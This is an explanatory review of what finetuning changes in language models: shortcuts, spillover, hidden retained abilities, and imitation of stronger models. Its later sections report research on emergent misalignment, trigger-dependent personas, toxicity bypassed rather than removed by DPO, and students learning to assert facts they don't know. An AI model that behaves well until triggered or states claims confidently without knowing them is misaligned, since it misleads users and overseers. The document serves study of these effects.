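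McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, then asked whether one finetuned model is representative of others from the same procedure. They finetuned BERT on MNLI 100 times from the same pretrained weights, varying only the order of the examples and the starting weights of the small classifier on top. Accuracy on MNLI stayed between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent, and pairs of models gave the same label to 93 per cent of examples on average. But on the HANS examples where word overlap gives the wrong answer, accuracy ranged from 5 to 55 per cent. On examples that swapped the subject and object, it ranged from 0 to 66 per cent, with a standard deviation of 17 points.

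Some variation between runs is only noise from a finite test set. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports finetuning the smaller version of BERT 1,000 times on another task. The test error had a standard deviation of 0.80 points, but the estimated standard deviation of the real differences between runs was only 0.21 points. This noise can't explain the HANS result, because with 1,000 examples for each template, it would contribute less than 2 points if errors were independent.

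All 100 models also failed on passives such as "The senators were helped by the managers", followed by "The senators helped the managers", with none scoring above 4 per cent. The experiment therefore contains both patterns that D'Amour and colleagues describe, since the models differed by chance in how they handled swapped subjects and objects but all failed on these passives. A developer who finetuned one model and tested it only on MNLI would not have seen either pattern.

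McCoy and colleagues attribute the scatter to the shape of the loss surface, which is the loss at every possible setting of the weights. The surface probably has many low points that fit the training data equally well, and small chance differences determine which one a run reaches. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports a later finding consistent with this explanation. Other researchers found that the models that generalised and those that relied on word overlap lay in separate basins of the surface.

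Finetuning runs with different random seeds can also disagree within the training domain. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) compared five seeds on a range of language tasks and found large differences in accuracy on several of them. In those cases, a developer who repeated the finetuning would at least see that the results were unstable.

### How much of this holds for current models

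These results are several years old, and BERT is much smaller than current language models. Nobody appears to have repeated the 100-run experiment on a large model. Cost is a likely reason, since *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) notes that comparisons across several seeds are rare because finetuning large models is expensive.

*Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) comes closer to testing recent models for shortcuts. It deletes all the nouns from inference problems and measures how much of a model's above-chance performance remains. Without nouns, it is usually hard to tell who did what to whom, so a model that still answers well may be relying on superficial cues or memorised test items, although the remaining words are sometimes enough for a sound inference. The table shows the percentage of above-chance performance that each model kept on MNLI and two other sets of inference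 problems, alongside the figures for a finetuned RoBERTa, a successor to BERT with more pretraining.

| Model | MNLI | RTE | ANLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (finetuned) | 72 | 19 | 24 |
| GPT-4o | 56 | 48 | 26 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 | 37 | 25 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 36 | 17 | 23 |

On MNLI, the larger models depended less than RoBERTa on the information left after the deletion, but on RTE, two of the three larger models depended on it more. These results don't suggest that the problem disappears with scale. They also don't show that finetuning causes it, because the models differ in many other ways. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes an explanation of how misleading correlations enter a model during finetuning, and reports a method for removing them that beat earlier ones on real finetuning tasks.

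In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, the closest recent counterpart to the 100 BERTs, Yang and Park (2026) pretrained 278 very small models on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two cities. The models never saw the cities' coordinates, so any map of the world they formed had to come from these statements. Yang and Park then finetuned every model to calculate the angle between two lines, each joining a pair of cities. In the finetuning examples, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all outside them. The test of generalisation mixed the two groups.

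The median accuracy was 0.89 on new examples of the familiar kind. On mixed examples, accuracy ranged from 0.07 to 0.50, and only 15 of the 278 models reached 0.30. Pretraining loss was a poor predictor of which models would do so, since only two of the 15 were among the 27 models with the lowest loss. McCoy and colleagues always started from the same pretrained weights, but Yang and Park could compare the effects of pretraining and finetuning. For most of the models they checked, the pretraining seed mattered much more than the finetuning seed.

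They trace the difference to the internal map each model had formed. In a separate version of the experiment, they supplied the cities' true coordinates inside the network, and accuracy on mixed examples rose from 0.17 to 0.90. Scrambled coordinates gave no improvement. The task is artificial, and no ordinary model scored above 0.50, so the numbers are weak evidence about summarisers. But the experiment shows that a model can do well on the finetuning task without the representation that would let it generalise further.

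### How finetuning can damage useful features

In the cases so far, the model failed because it learned the wrong rule or lacked a good representation to begin with. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) describes another mechanism, in which pretraining supplies good features and finetuning distorts them. Features are quantities the network computes from its input, and its last layer, the head, turns them into an answer. The paper compares full finetuning, which changes all the weights, with linear probing, which trains only the head.

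For example, suppose the right answer is always $x_1 + x_2$. The network computes a feature $b_1 x_1 + b_2 x_2$ and multiplies it by a head $v$. After pretraining, the feature is already correct, with $b_1 = b_2 = 1$, but the head is new and starts at zero. In every finetuning example, $x_2$ is 0.

Linear probing raises v to 1, which makes the network correct on all inputs. Full finetuning changes v and $b_1$ together until their product is 1. It never changes $b_2$, because $x_2$ is zero throughout the training data and the gradient for $b_2$ is therefore zero. When the steps are very small, $v^2 - b_1^2$ keeps its initial value of −1, so training ends with v at about 0.79 and $b_1$ at about 1.27. The network then computes $x_1 + 0.79x_2$, which is correct when $x_2$ is zero, as in the training data, but wrong for any other value of $x_2$.

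Stopping earlier or later wouldn't help. To be right about $x_2$, the network would need the head to reach 1, but by then $b_1$ would have grown to 1.41 and the network would be wrong about $x_1$. Kumar and colleagues' proof uses the same reasoning. Finetuning leaves the features unchanged in directions that the training data doesn't cover, so the network can be right there only if the head comes close to its ideal value. If the head starts far from this value, the network is wrong on some inputs at every point in training, because moving the head that far also changes the features for the training data a lot, which causes errors on that data.

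Their experiments used image classifiers and ten pairs of training and test domains, such as sketches and photographs of the same objects.

| Method | Accuracy in the training domain (%) | Accuracy in other domains (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full finetuning | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Linear probing | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| Linear probing, then full finetuning | 85.7 | 68.9 |

Full finetuning scores higher than linear probing on the training domain but about 7 points lower elsewhere, so testing only on the training domain would hide the loss. Full finetuning did better on two of the ten test sets, both of which closely imitate the training data. Linear probing before full finetuning gave the best averages both on the training domain and elsewhere, as the theory predicts, because the head no longer starts far from a good value. The direct measurements of distortion are less striking. In one dataset, finetuning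 moved the features of familiar images only about 13 per cent further than those of unfamiliar ones.

It isn't clear how much of this applies to a language model that writes summaries. The damage in the proof comes from a head that starts out random or at zero. The BERT models in the HANS experiments had a new, random classifier, but a summariser normally keeps its output layer from pretraining, which already suits its features, so the mechanism may be weaker.

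### Does training pick the shortcut?

Underspecification means that a shortcut is one of the procedures that fit the data. Whether the model learns the shortcut depends on its inductive bias, which is its tendency to learn some rules rather than others when both fit the data.

*Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) describes an earlier finding that two things predict how much a feature will influence a finetuned model: how easily the model can extract the feature after pretraining, and how much evidence the finetuning data provide for using it. As its title indicates, the paper extends the finding about extractable features to reinforcement learning. The "cheapest" rule in the argument for suspicion can then be understood more precisely as the one whose features are easiest to extract. Pretraining could therefore also favour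 the intended rule, by making the features that rule needs easy to extract.

Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues tested this possibility in *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020). They finetuned models to sort sentences into two classes, using data that fitted two rules equally well. One rule was linguistic, such as whether the main verb ends in "-ing", and the other was superficial, such as whether "the" comes before "a". They then tested each model on sentences where the two rules gave opposite answers. Across 20 such tasks, they compared RoBERTa models pretrained on between 1 million and 1 billion words with the public version, which was pretrained on about 30 billion.

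Models with little pretraining could already represent the linguistic features, since they learned the linguistic rule when it was the only one that fitted the data. When a superficial rule fitted too, though, they strongly tended to learn that one instead. Only the public model, pretrained on 30 billion words, learned the linguistic rule with some regularity in these cases. The researchers also replaced between 0.1 and 1 per cent of the training examples with ones that fitted only the linguistic rule. Models with more pretraining generally needed fewer of these examples to learn it, and the public model needed few or none.

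This is the best reason to think that the HANS results overstate the danger for current models. BERT was pretrained on about 3.3 billion tokens, roughly a tenth of what RoBERTa had, and current models have had far more than either. If the trend continues, a current model may well learn to work out an article's main point rather than copy its opening. But the linguistic rules in the experiment concern single sentences, and finding the main point of a long document is much harder. If copying the opening makes fewer mistakes, as in the invented example, news data also favour the shortcut over the intended rule, a case Warstadt and colleagues did not test.

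Yang and Park suggest a way to make the score in the training domain more informative. In ordinary finetuning, their models with poor internal maps fitted the task by reshaping those maps. When they penalised such changes, models with poor maps could no longer fit the task well, and accuracy on familiar examples spread out between 0.10 and 0.86. Its correlation with accuracy on mixed examples rose from 0.51 to 0.67.

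## What changes inside a model when it is finetuned, and how far does the change reach?

The experiments on shortcuts used a model's answers to carefully chosen questions to judge what it had learned. Researchers can also compare the network before and after finetuning to see whether training rebuilt its internal procedures or only redirected them. If the old procedures survive, a finetuned model may still have abilities that it no longer shows. How far a change spreads also matters, because people will use a summariser finetuned on news for many documents that its training didn't cover.

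### A thin layer over old abilities

Nobody knows exactly which procedures an ordinary language model contains, so it is hard to tell whether finetuning has altered them. In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2024) therefore used small models whose procedures they had chosen. They made some with Tracr, a tool that translates a short program directly into a network's weights, and trained others on strings of letters from an artificial grammar.

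Their main experiment used networks that had learned in pretraining to count how often the letter "a" appears in a string. They finetuned these networks to count "b" instead. In some versions, every finetuning string contained exactly one more "b" than "a", so a network could get the right answer by counting "a" as before and adding one. This shortcut fails on strings without the pattern. They also varied the share of counting examples in pretraining that involved counting "b", from 0.1 to 30 per cent.

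Networks with almost no practice generally did well only on strings with the pattern. Those with more practice learned to count "b" properly even when most of the finetuning strings had the pattern, as long as some didn't. This agrees with Warstadt and colleagues' finding that pretraining can make the intended rule easier to learn. But the networks were not good at counting "b" when finetuning began, so finetuning taught them part of the skill.

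Jain and colleagues then looked inside the networks that had barely been trained to count "b" and had relied on the shortcut. In those finetuned at a low learning rate, removing only 5 to 15 neurons (individual computing units) restored the ability to count "a", while accuracy on "b" fell. Linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a quantity from a network's internal signals, could usually still recover the number of "a"s. Jain and colleagues call the small addition from finetuning a "wrapper". If f is the old procedure, which counts "a", and g is the wrapper, which adds one, then the finetuned network computes g(f(x)).

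Further training on the original task, which researchers also use to look for hidden abilities, quickly brought the old skill back. Networks with more practice at counting "b" could count "a" again after 100 to 1,000 steps, and those with very little took about 3,000. Networks that had never learned to count "a" needed about 4,500 steps and a higher learning rate.

Whether a wrapper does harm depends on the function f that it wraps. Suppose the wrapper g only turns the output of f into three neutral sentences. If f already finds the main point of any document, the summariser should also work on court rulings. If f finds the opening paragraph instead, the summariser produces an unfaithful summary. The change inside the network is small in both cases, so its size doesn't tell a developer whether finetuning has closed a capability gap.

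Jain and colleagues also tested small language models that write children's stories. They pretrained the models to include features such as a plot twist on request, then finetuned them to stop writing twists. With one finetuning method, only 12 per cent of stories still had a twist. After 30 steps of training to write twists again, 56 per cent had one. A control model that had never seen twists in pretraining also started at 12 per cent but reached only 31 per cent after 30 steps. After 3,000 steps, the control was at 81 per cent and the model pretrained on twists was at 75, so the evidence that the ability survived is how quickly the twists returned.

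These experiments have several limits. Counting a letter is a single, well-defined function, whereas summarising a ruling draws on many skills, some of which a model may have only partly. The researchers also knew that each network had a procedure that finetuning could use. They defend this setup by arguing that a model pretrained on a huge body of text is unlikely to lack every relevant ability. That may well be true, but it is part of what is in dispute when someone asks whether a summariser lacks an ability. The wrappers were also thinnest at the lowest learning rate, a hundredth of the pretraining rate. At a tenth of the pretraining rate, finetuning sometimes damaged the old procedure. OLMo 2's peak finetuning rate fell between these, at about a thirtieth of its pretraining peak.

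### Comparisons of ordinary models

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) compared base models with their finetuned versions one token at a time. The finetuned version of Llama 2 7B answered 1,000 requests. At every position in each answer, they gave the base model the request and the answer so far, and checked how it ranked the finetuned model's next token. The base model ranked 77.7 per cent of these tokens first and 92.2 per cent among its top three. Two other pairs of models gave similar results.

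The tokens that the base model ranked lower were mostly words such as "However", "Here" and "cannot", which organise an answer or introduce a refusal. The models usually agreed on the words that carried information, and they differed most near the start of an answer. Lin and colleagues then tried to get the same effect without finetuning, by putting general instructions and three examples in a suitable style before each request. With this prompt, some strong base models matched or outscored finetuned versions. This is good evidence that finetuning had mostly brought out what the base models could already do.

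But the percentages can make the two models seem more alike than they are, because the base model was always continuing an answer that the finetuned model had begun. If the base model had been writing alone and had agreed with the finetuned model 77.7 per cent of the time, independently at each position, it would have produced the same first 20 tokens in only about 0.6 per cent of cases (0.777²⁰). The percentages also give every token equal weight, although a summary of a ruling may depend on a single word, such as "granted" or "dismissed". The models date from 2023, and developers now devote a larger share of computing to training after pretraining, so the figures may not hold for current models.

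Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, looked for the mechanism inside GPT-2 medium, a small and by then old language model. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), the method of training on preferred and rejected answers, to make it write fewer insults and obscenities. Part of each layer in such a network computes

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i \sigma(k_i \cdot x)\, v_i$$

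where x is the network's internal state at a given token, and σ is a function that is close to zero for most negative inputs. Each neuron i has a key vector $k_i$, which determines when it becomes active, and a value vector $v_i$, which it adds to the state when it does. Some of the value vectors made toxic words more likely.

After DPO training on about 6,000 pairs of texts, the model's average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208. The toxic vectors were almost unchanged, but many tiny adjustments in earlier layers had shifted the state x so that it lined up less often with the toxic neurons' keys. When Lee and colleagues multiplied seven of these keys by ten, toxicity rose to 0.458. They concluded that DPO had bypassed the ability to produce toxic text without removing it.

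In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) found this account of the mechanism incomplete. In each of four models, including GPT-2 medium and Llama 3.1 8B, they set the 256 most toxic neurons to their post-DPO activity without changing the rest of the model. This reproduced only 2.5 to 24 per cent of the reduction in toxicity. Most of the effect came from small shifts across very many neurons, some of which promote the opposite of toxic language. When Yang and colleagues set four large groups of neurons to their post-DPO activity, toxicity fell further than under DPO in two models and nearly as far in the other two.

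The correction concerns where DPO acts. It doesn't suggest that the toxic vectors had disappeared, since the value vectors hardly changed in any of the four models. The results complicate the idea of a wrapper, because Jain and colleagues could remove theirs by deleting a few neurons, while DPO's changes were spread through the network. Lee and colleagues suspect that the difference may come from the penalty for departing from the original model, which discourages large changes in any one place.

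The toxicity experiments and the one on plot twists were all attempts to make a model stop doing something. They show that finetuning often fails to delete an ability, but not how often it can add one. A summariser needs finetuning to bring out or supply an ability, and the networks that learned to count "b" show that finetuning can sometimes supply part of one.

### Habits that depend on the context

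Experiments from 2026 suggest that a model can keep an ability even when finetuning has sharply lowered its score. Researchers finetuned several recent models, including Qwen and Llama, on another model's answers to everyday chat requests. They mainly used LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and learns a small correction to them. The finetuned models kept most of their scores for following instructions and answering multiple-choice questions, but some scored much lower on difficult maths problems, which take many steps of reasoning. Removing the few maths problems from the training data made no difference.

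The researchers tested whether the ability had gone by training models on an even mixture of examples labelled "mode A" and "mode B". Only the mode B examples contained the other model's answers. Performance on maths problems fell when the prompt specified mode B, but not when it specified mode A.

This suggests that the model learned a habit that depends on the prompt. The two tests used the same weights and questions and differed only in a short label in the prompt. If training had destroyed the model's procedures for doing mathematics, the label could not have restored them. More likely, as the researchers also think, the model had learned to reason in another model's style and did so poorly.

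The mode A examples might have protected an ability that training on the other model's answers would otherwise have worn away. The researchers' other results partly address this objection. They took models trained without any mode A examples and briefly finetuned them on chat answers that the same models had written before the damage. This usually restored most of the lost performance, even though a small set of chat answers could hardly have taught them difficult mathematics. Starting a solution with some of the original model's words also helped.

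The habit explains much of the damage, but perhaps not all of it. When the researchers trained all the weights instead of using LoRA, the Qwen models still did well in mode A, but Llama 70B did worse in both modes and only partly recovered. Allowing one damaged Qwen model up to 64 attempts per problem narrowed but did not close its gap with the original.

### How far a change spreads

The mode labels limited how far a change reached, but finetuning often affects requests that look nothing like the training data. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, finetuned two base models on a single narrow task at a time, such as writing a poem for a given title. They then asked the models for ordinary things, like recipes or biographies, and had a language model compare the answers with those of the same base model after standard finetuning on varied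 instructions. They also tried training on varied answers with the instructions removed. The table shows how often each model won the comparison, where 50 per cent means equal quality.

| Finetuning data | Llama 2 7B (%) | OLMo 7B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 2.4 | 4.7 |
| Varied answers without the instructions | 43.3 | 43.7 |
| Maths word problems | 23.7 | 30.3 |
| Poems | 22.9 | 21.9 |
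| Short Python programs | 16.9 | 10.4 |
| Recipes | 14.6 | 21.5 |
| Chess games | 2.1 | 6.3 |

Training on poems alone made the models follow many other kinds of instruction. They wrote verse when a request resembled those in training, but gave a recipe when asked for one. They couldn't have learned to do this from the poems, so they must have learned it in pretraining. Hewitt and colleagues supported this by testing how Llama 2 ranked answers. It gave the right answer to an instruction a higher probability than the answer to a different, random instruction 80.4 per cent of the time before finetuning and 77.4 per cent afterwards. The base model could already match answers to instructions, but it gave both answers too little probability to write either.

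They also showed how small the necessary change can be. They wrote three simple rules by hand, which gradually raise the probability of ending the answer, discourage repetition and adjust the probabilities of 15 tokens. When they multiplied the base model's probabilities by those from the rules, without changing any weights, Llama 2 achieved a win rate of 24.4 per cent.

These win rates are well below 50 per cent, so narrow training didn't match standard training. The chess results also show that not all finetuning has this effect. Llama 2's pretraining data might have included instructions and answers, which would make its results less surprising. But OLMo's developers had not deliberately included any, and its results were similar.

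Narrow training can also spread unwanted behaviour. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues finetuned GPT-4o to answer programming requests with insecure code, and the model then gave hostile answers to questions unrelated to programming. They conclude that this effect, which they call emergent misalignment, depends on training data that implicitly conveys malicious intent, and that it differs from a model simply ceasing to refuse harmful requests. They saw more of it when a question resembled the training data, for example when they asked for the answer in Python.

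The effect also depended strongly on the role that the prompt gave the model. Betley and colleagues finetuned base models and varied the label that marked the model's turn in a conversation. Models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 58.2 per cent of the time when the label implied that the model was an assistant, but 5.6 per cent of the time when it implied that the model was a second user. For models trained on secure code, the rates were 2.6 and 1.6 per cent. The behaviour therefore spread to many topics but stayed closely tied to the assistant role.

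According to *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), other researchers have produced emergent misalignment in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models by finetuning them on data such as bad medical advice, and a rank-1 LoRA adapter was enough to do it. Such an adapter adds a correction $ab^\top$ to a weight matrix, so it responds to one direction in its input and changes the output along one direction.

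*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff et al., 2026) compared models' internal activity before and after narrow finetuning. The changes on training prompts overlapped moderately to highly with those on unrelated evaluation prompts, so finetuning seems to have shifted the model in similar directions on both. Activity on the evaluation prompts before finetuning also predicted how well aligned the answers would be afterwards. This suggests that the spread of finetuning's effects depends partly on how the model already represented those prompts.

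Misbehaviour is not the only thing that spreads in this way. In *Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues finetuned GPT-4.1 on just 208 examples in which it answered requests for a bird species with names that had gone out of use since the 19th century. Afterwards it sometimes behaved on other topics as though it were living in that century, and said that the United States had 38 states. They offer a tentative explanation in terms of Bayes' rule,

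$$P(M \mid D) \propto P(D \mid M)\, P(M)$$

where M is a way for the model to behave and D is the finetuning data. A modern assistant would be very unlikely to give only outdated names. A 19th-century speaker would be far more likely to, but so would a speaker who is old-fashioned only about birds. Since all the training questions are about birds, the data can't separate these last two, and the choice depends on P(M), the model's prior tendency to behave in each way. Pretraining presumably included many writers from the 19th century and none who slipped into it only when naming birds, which would favour the broader change.

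The same problem affects the news summariser. If every training example is a newspaper article, nothing in the data indicates where a new habit should stop. Contrasting examples can provide that information. In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 to answer personal questions as Adolf Hitler might have done. Those examples had a distinctive format, and the other 97 per cent of the data consisted of ordinary, well-behaved answers. The model then adopted the persona only when the format was present. The mode A examples seem to have worked similarly for mathematics.

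### The bound on finetuning spillover

A mathematical result explains why a small change to the weights may still affect unrelated inputs. *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, by Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues, uses the term "finetuning spillover" for unexpected changes elsewhere after training on a few examples. The gradient $J_x$ measures how the model's output for input x responds to each weight, so a small change Δ in the weights changes that output by about $J_x \cdot \Delta$. Training on a few examples moves the weights almost entirely along the gradients for those examples, so it will also change the output for any other input whose gradient points partly the same way.

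For example, take a model that computes $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$, with both weights starting at zero, and train it to output 1 for the input (1, 1). Gradient descent moves both weights to 0.5. The output for (1, 0) is now 0.5, although nobody trained the model on that input. The output for (10, 0) changes even more, to 5, though that input is much further from the training example. The output for (1, −1) is still 0. Training on one input changes the output for another if their gradients overlap, regardless of how similar the inputs look.

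Awasthi and colleagues define spillover as half the average squared change in output over some other set of inputs. For training with squared error that stays close to the starting weights, they prove that

$$\text{spillover} \ge c\left(\frac{\gamma\, r}{\sigma}\right)^2$$

Here r is the total size of the change that training must make on the finetuning examples, σ measures how strongly the outputs for those examples respond to the weights, and c is a constant. The overlap γ is small if training can move the weights in at least one direction that has little effect on the other inputs. In the example, if (1, 0) is the only other input, then r = 1, σ = √2 and γ² = ½, so the bound is c/4. The actual spillover is ½ × 0.5² = ⅛, which equals the bound when c = ½.

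Keeping the weights close to their starting values is not enough to prevent spillover. In experiments with a small attention network, penalizing changes to the weights made those changes smaller, but considerable spillover remained when the overlap was large. This fits Lee and colleagues' finding that barely visible changes to individual weights could more than halve a model's toxicity.

Awasthi and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still need to confirm the explanation for large language models. Their experiments used simple models, and language models normally train on a different loss. The bound also weakens as the number of finetuning examples grows, so it is more informative for 208 bird names than for thousands of news articles. It measures only how much the outputs change, so spillover includes improvements, such as when a model finetuned on news becomes better at summarising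 rulings.

### Do dispositions spread more readily than abilities?

A disposition is a tendency to respond in a certain way, such as answering a request instead of continuing it, or speaking like someone from the 19th century. Finetuning on Hewitt and colleagues' poems or on the outdated bird names changed models' dispositions across many unrelated topics. Abilities seem to spread less easily. The BERT models in McCoy and colleagues' experiments learned to sort the standard sentence pairs correctly, but most didn't apply their knowledge of grammar to pairs where the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

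Zhang and Wu (2024), in *Dissecting Learning and Forgetting in Language Model Finetuning*, come closest to measuring the two side by side. They finetuned GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models on up to a million abstracts of medical papers. To separate what the models had learned, they had ChatGPT rewrite passages so that only the topic, the style or the facts differed. If $x_i^A$ and $x_i^B$ are two versions of a passage that differ only in style, the average over N passages,

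$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left[\log p(x_i^A) - \log p(x_i^B)\right]$$

measures how strongly the model prefers one style to the other. They used the same calculation for topics, and for true statements against false ones.

Most of the change in the models' predictions came from assigning higher probability to medical topics and academic prose. Much of this shift appeared within the first 1,000 to 10,000 abstracts, especially in predictions of a text's opening words. The models could learn it with LoRA while training well under 1 per cent of the parameters. They learned facts slowly, and with so few trainable parameters they learned far fewer facts from the larger training sets.

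The comparison somewhat favors style over facts, because style affects nearly every word of a passage, while a fact may affect only one or two. Style can therefore account for a large share of the change in probability without accounting for a large share of what matters to a reader. Recalling a fact is a different kind of ability from working out how a court decided a case. Zhang and Wu also mention that the pretraining data may already have included the topics and styles but probably lacked many of the medical facts.

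That last point suggests another explanation for the pattern, which is that anything the model already has may spread easily, whether it is a disposition or an ability. The models trained on poems could give people recipes because they already knew how to write recipes. Their new disposition to answer spread and brought out this unused ability, which it could not have done if the ability had been missing. Nobody seems to have tested these explanations against each other by finetuning one model on a disposition and an ability that were equally familiar from pretraining, then measuring how far each spread.

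Even if a new manner and a new ability spread equally, researchers would probably notice the manner first. A single sentence can reveal it, while showing that a model has an ability takes many correct answers to varied questions.

Both explanations raise a similar worry about the news summariser. The short, neutral, confident style of its training examples will probably carry over to court rulings, because a request to summarise a ruling looks much like a request to summarise an article. But the model will report the right outcome only if it has the ability to do so and its new habits don't interfere. In the mathematics experiments, a style that the models picked up from ordinary chat did interfere, making them worse at problems they had been able to solve.

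## Does training on a stronger model's answers close the gap or copy its style?

Developers often finetune a weaker model (the student) on answers from a stronger one (the teacher), hoping to make the student more capable. Researchers call this distillation, or imitation when the teacher is a commercial product that developers can only query. People take a long time to write good example answers, while a teacher can supply thousands cheaply. The student may pick up some of the teacher's abilities, but the teacher's recognisable style is much easier to copy.

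### Copies of ChatGPT

By early 2023, several groups had finetuned openly available models on ChatGPT's answers and reported results close to ChatGPT's own. One group claimed that its model, Vicuna, reached 90 per cent of ChatGPT's quality. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained their own imitation models to find out what such models gain from the finetuning. They started from GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and from LLaMA, Meta's open model, with 7 or 13 billion, and varied the imitation data from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens.

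The researchers tried two kinds of imitation. For broad imitation, they collected ChatGPT's answers to whatever people had asked it, including about 50,000 conversations that users had shared on a website. For imitation of a single task, they had ChatGPT write 6,000 short questions and answers like those in Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge about topics on Wikipedia.

About 70 crowd workers then compared the broad copies with ChatGPT on 255 new prompts, without knowing which model had written which answer. They rated about 70 per cent of the copies' answers as at least as good as ChatGPT's. The copies were clearly better than the base models at keeping to the task, which the base models often failed to do. But broad imitation either didn't improve accuracy over the base model or reduced it on Natural Questions, a programming test and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions.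 Adding more imitation data didn't help, but using a larger base model did.

The table shows the percentage of Natural Questions that each version of LLaMA answered correctly. ChatGPT scored 31.

| Finetuning data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 17 | 20 |
| Varied ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 questions like those in the test | 22 | 27 |

Training the larger base model to imitate ChatGPT on the single task closed 7 points of the 11-point gap between the two. Six thousand questions can cover only a small fraction of Wikipedia, so most of the gain probably came from facts LLaMA had already learned in pretraining.

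Some of the fall from 20 to 15 may also have come from the form of the answers. The test gives credit only for an exact match with the reference answer. Gudibande and colleagues had told ChatGPT to keep the 6,000 answers to a few words, while students trained on the shared conversations learned to write paragraphs. A student that gives the right year within a paragraph can score zero. Gudibande and colleagues attribute the losses to a tension between conversational training data and the tests. The fall therefore doesn't show that the student had forgotten anything. The lack of improvement on MMLU is better evidence that broad imitation added no knowledge, because style has less effect on multiple-choice scores.

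Their explanation is that ChatGPT had learned far more in pretraining than LLaMA had, and that imitation data a thousand times smaller than a pretraining set couldn't make up the difference. They agree with the view that finetuning mainly trains a model to draw on its own knowledge. They also warn that when a teacher states facts the student doesn't know, the student learns to assert things without knowing them. A summariser could learn the same habit from a teacher that understands legal terms better than it does, and would then state the outcome of a ruling confidently even if it hadn't worked it out.

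Gudibande and colleagues' experiment was limited to supervised finetuning and fairly simple ways of collecting data. ChatGPT may also have seen some of the test questions in pretraining, which would have made the gap between it and the student models look larger than it was.

### Why the raters were misled

Gudibande and colleagues measured how closely the copies of LLaMA matched ChatGPT's style. To set an upper limit, they compared ChatGPT's answers with a second set of its own answers to the same prompts.

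| Measure | Base model | After 150 million tokens | Second ChatGPT answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 81% | 83% |
| Ends with a summary when ChatGPT does | 2% | 48% | 55% |
| Correlation with the length of ChatGPT's answer | −0.11 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Has an authoritative tone | 57% | 98% | 98% |

The tone had changed completely after only 20 million tokens. By these measures, the copies were nearly indistinguishable from ChatGPT, although they had learned no more facts. In one example, the researchers asked how one reinforcement learning method improves on another. The copy's answer had an overview, a list of differences and a closing summary, like ChatGPT's, but its content was completely wrong. Only a rater who knew the subject or looked it up would have noticed the errors.

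The choice of prompts probably helped the copies too. Gudibande and colleagues left out programming requests because crowd workers couldn't judge the answers reliably, and programming was one of the skills that imitation had failed to improve. Using GPT-4 as the judge didn't solve the problem, since its ratings followed the same trends. These results fit Wentworth's 2021 prediction that training on human approval would produce output that looks good without being good, although the copies learned to look good by imitating the teacher's style, without any training on approval.

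### The superficial alignment hypothesis

In the same month, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) took a similar view of finetuning in *LIMA* but reached a much more hopeful conclusion. They proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which says that alignment (here, training a model to respond as users want) mainly selects a format for abilities gained in pretraining. In Jain and colleagues' terms, such training would add little more than a wrapper. Zhou and colleagues inferred that a small set of examples should be enough for alignment.

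They tested this by finetuning LLaMA 65B on 1,000 examples, most of them written by people. They took 750 from online forums and how-to articles, wrote 200 themselves, and drew the last 50 from a collection of language tasks such as summarisation. The requests varied, but the answers all had the style of a helpful assistant. Crowd workers then compared this model, LIMA, with other models on 300 prompts. They rated LIMA's answer equal or better in 43 per cent of comparisons with GPT-4, 58 per cent with Google's Bard, and 65 per cent with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback.

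A smaller experiment supports the hypothesis more directly. None of LIMA's 1,000 training examples was a conversation with several turns, and the model often lost track of what the user wanted in longer conversations. When Zhou and colleagues added 30 conversations to the training data, the share of excellent replies rose from 45 to 76 per cent, and failures fell from 15 in 42 replies to 1 in 46. Thirty conversations could hardly have taught the model to converse, so they most likely brought out an ability it already had.

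The main comparison is weaker evidence. The 43 per cent includes ties, so the raters preferred GPT-4's answer in the other 57 per cent of cases. Zhou and colleagues also relied on judgements of answer quality and ran no standard test of knowledge or problem solving, a central complaint in *The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis is probably false*, a short critique of their paper. This matters because Gudibande and colleagues' copies did even better against ChatGPT in crowd workers' judgements, yet showed no gain in knowledge on standard tests.

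The critique also argues that a small set of good answers can't rule out a dishonest or harmful writer who behaves well until something triggers a change. This is another case of underspecification, and it shows what could happen but not how often it does. The critique concedes that Zhou and colleagues never say how good a model must be to count as sufficiently tuned. The hypothesis also doesn't specify how few examples count as "small", which is one reason *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) restates it in terms of task complexity.

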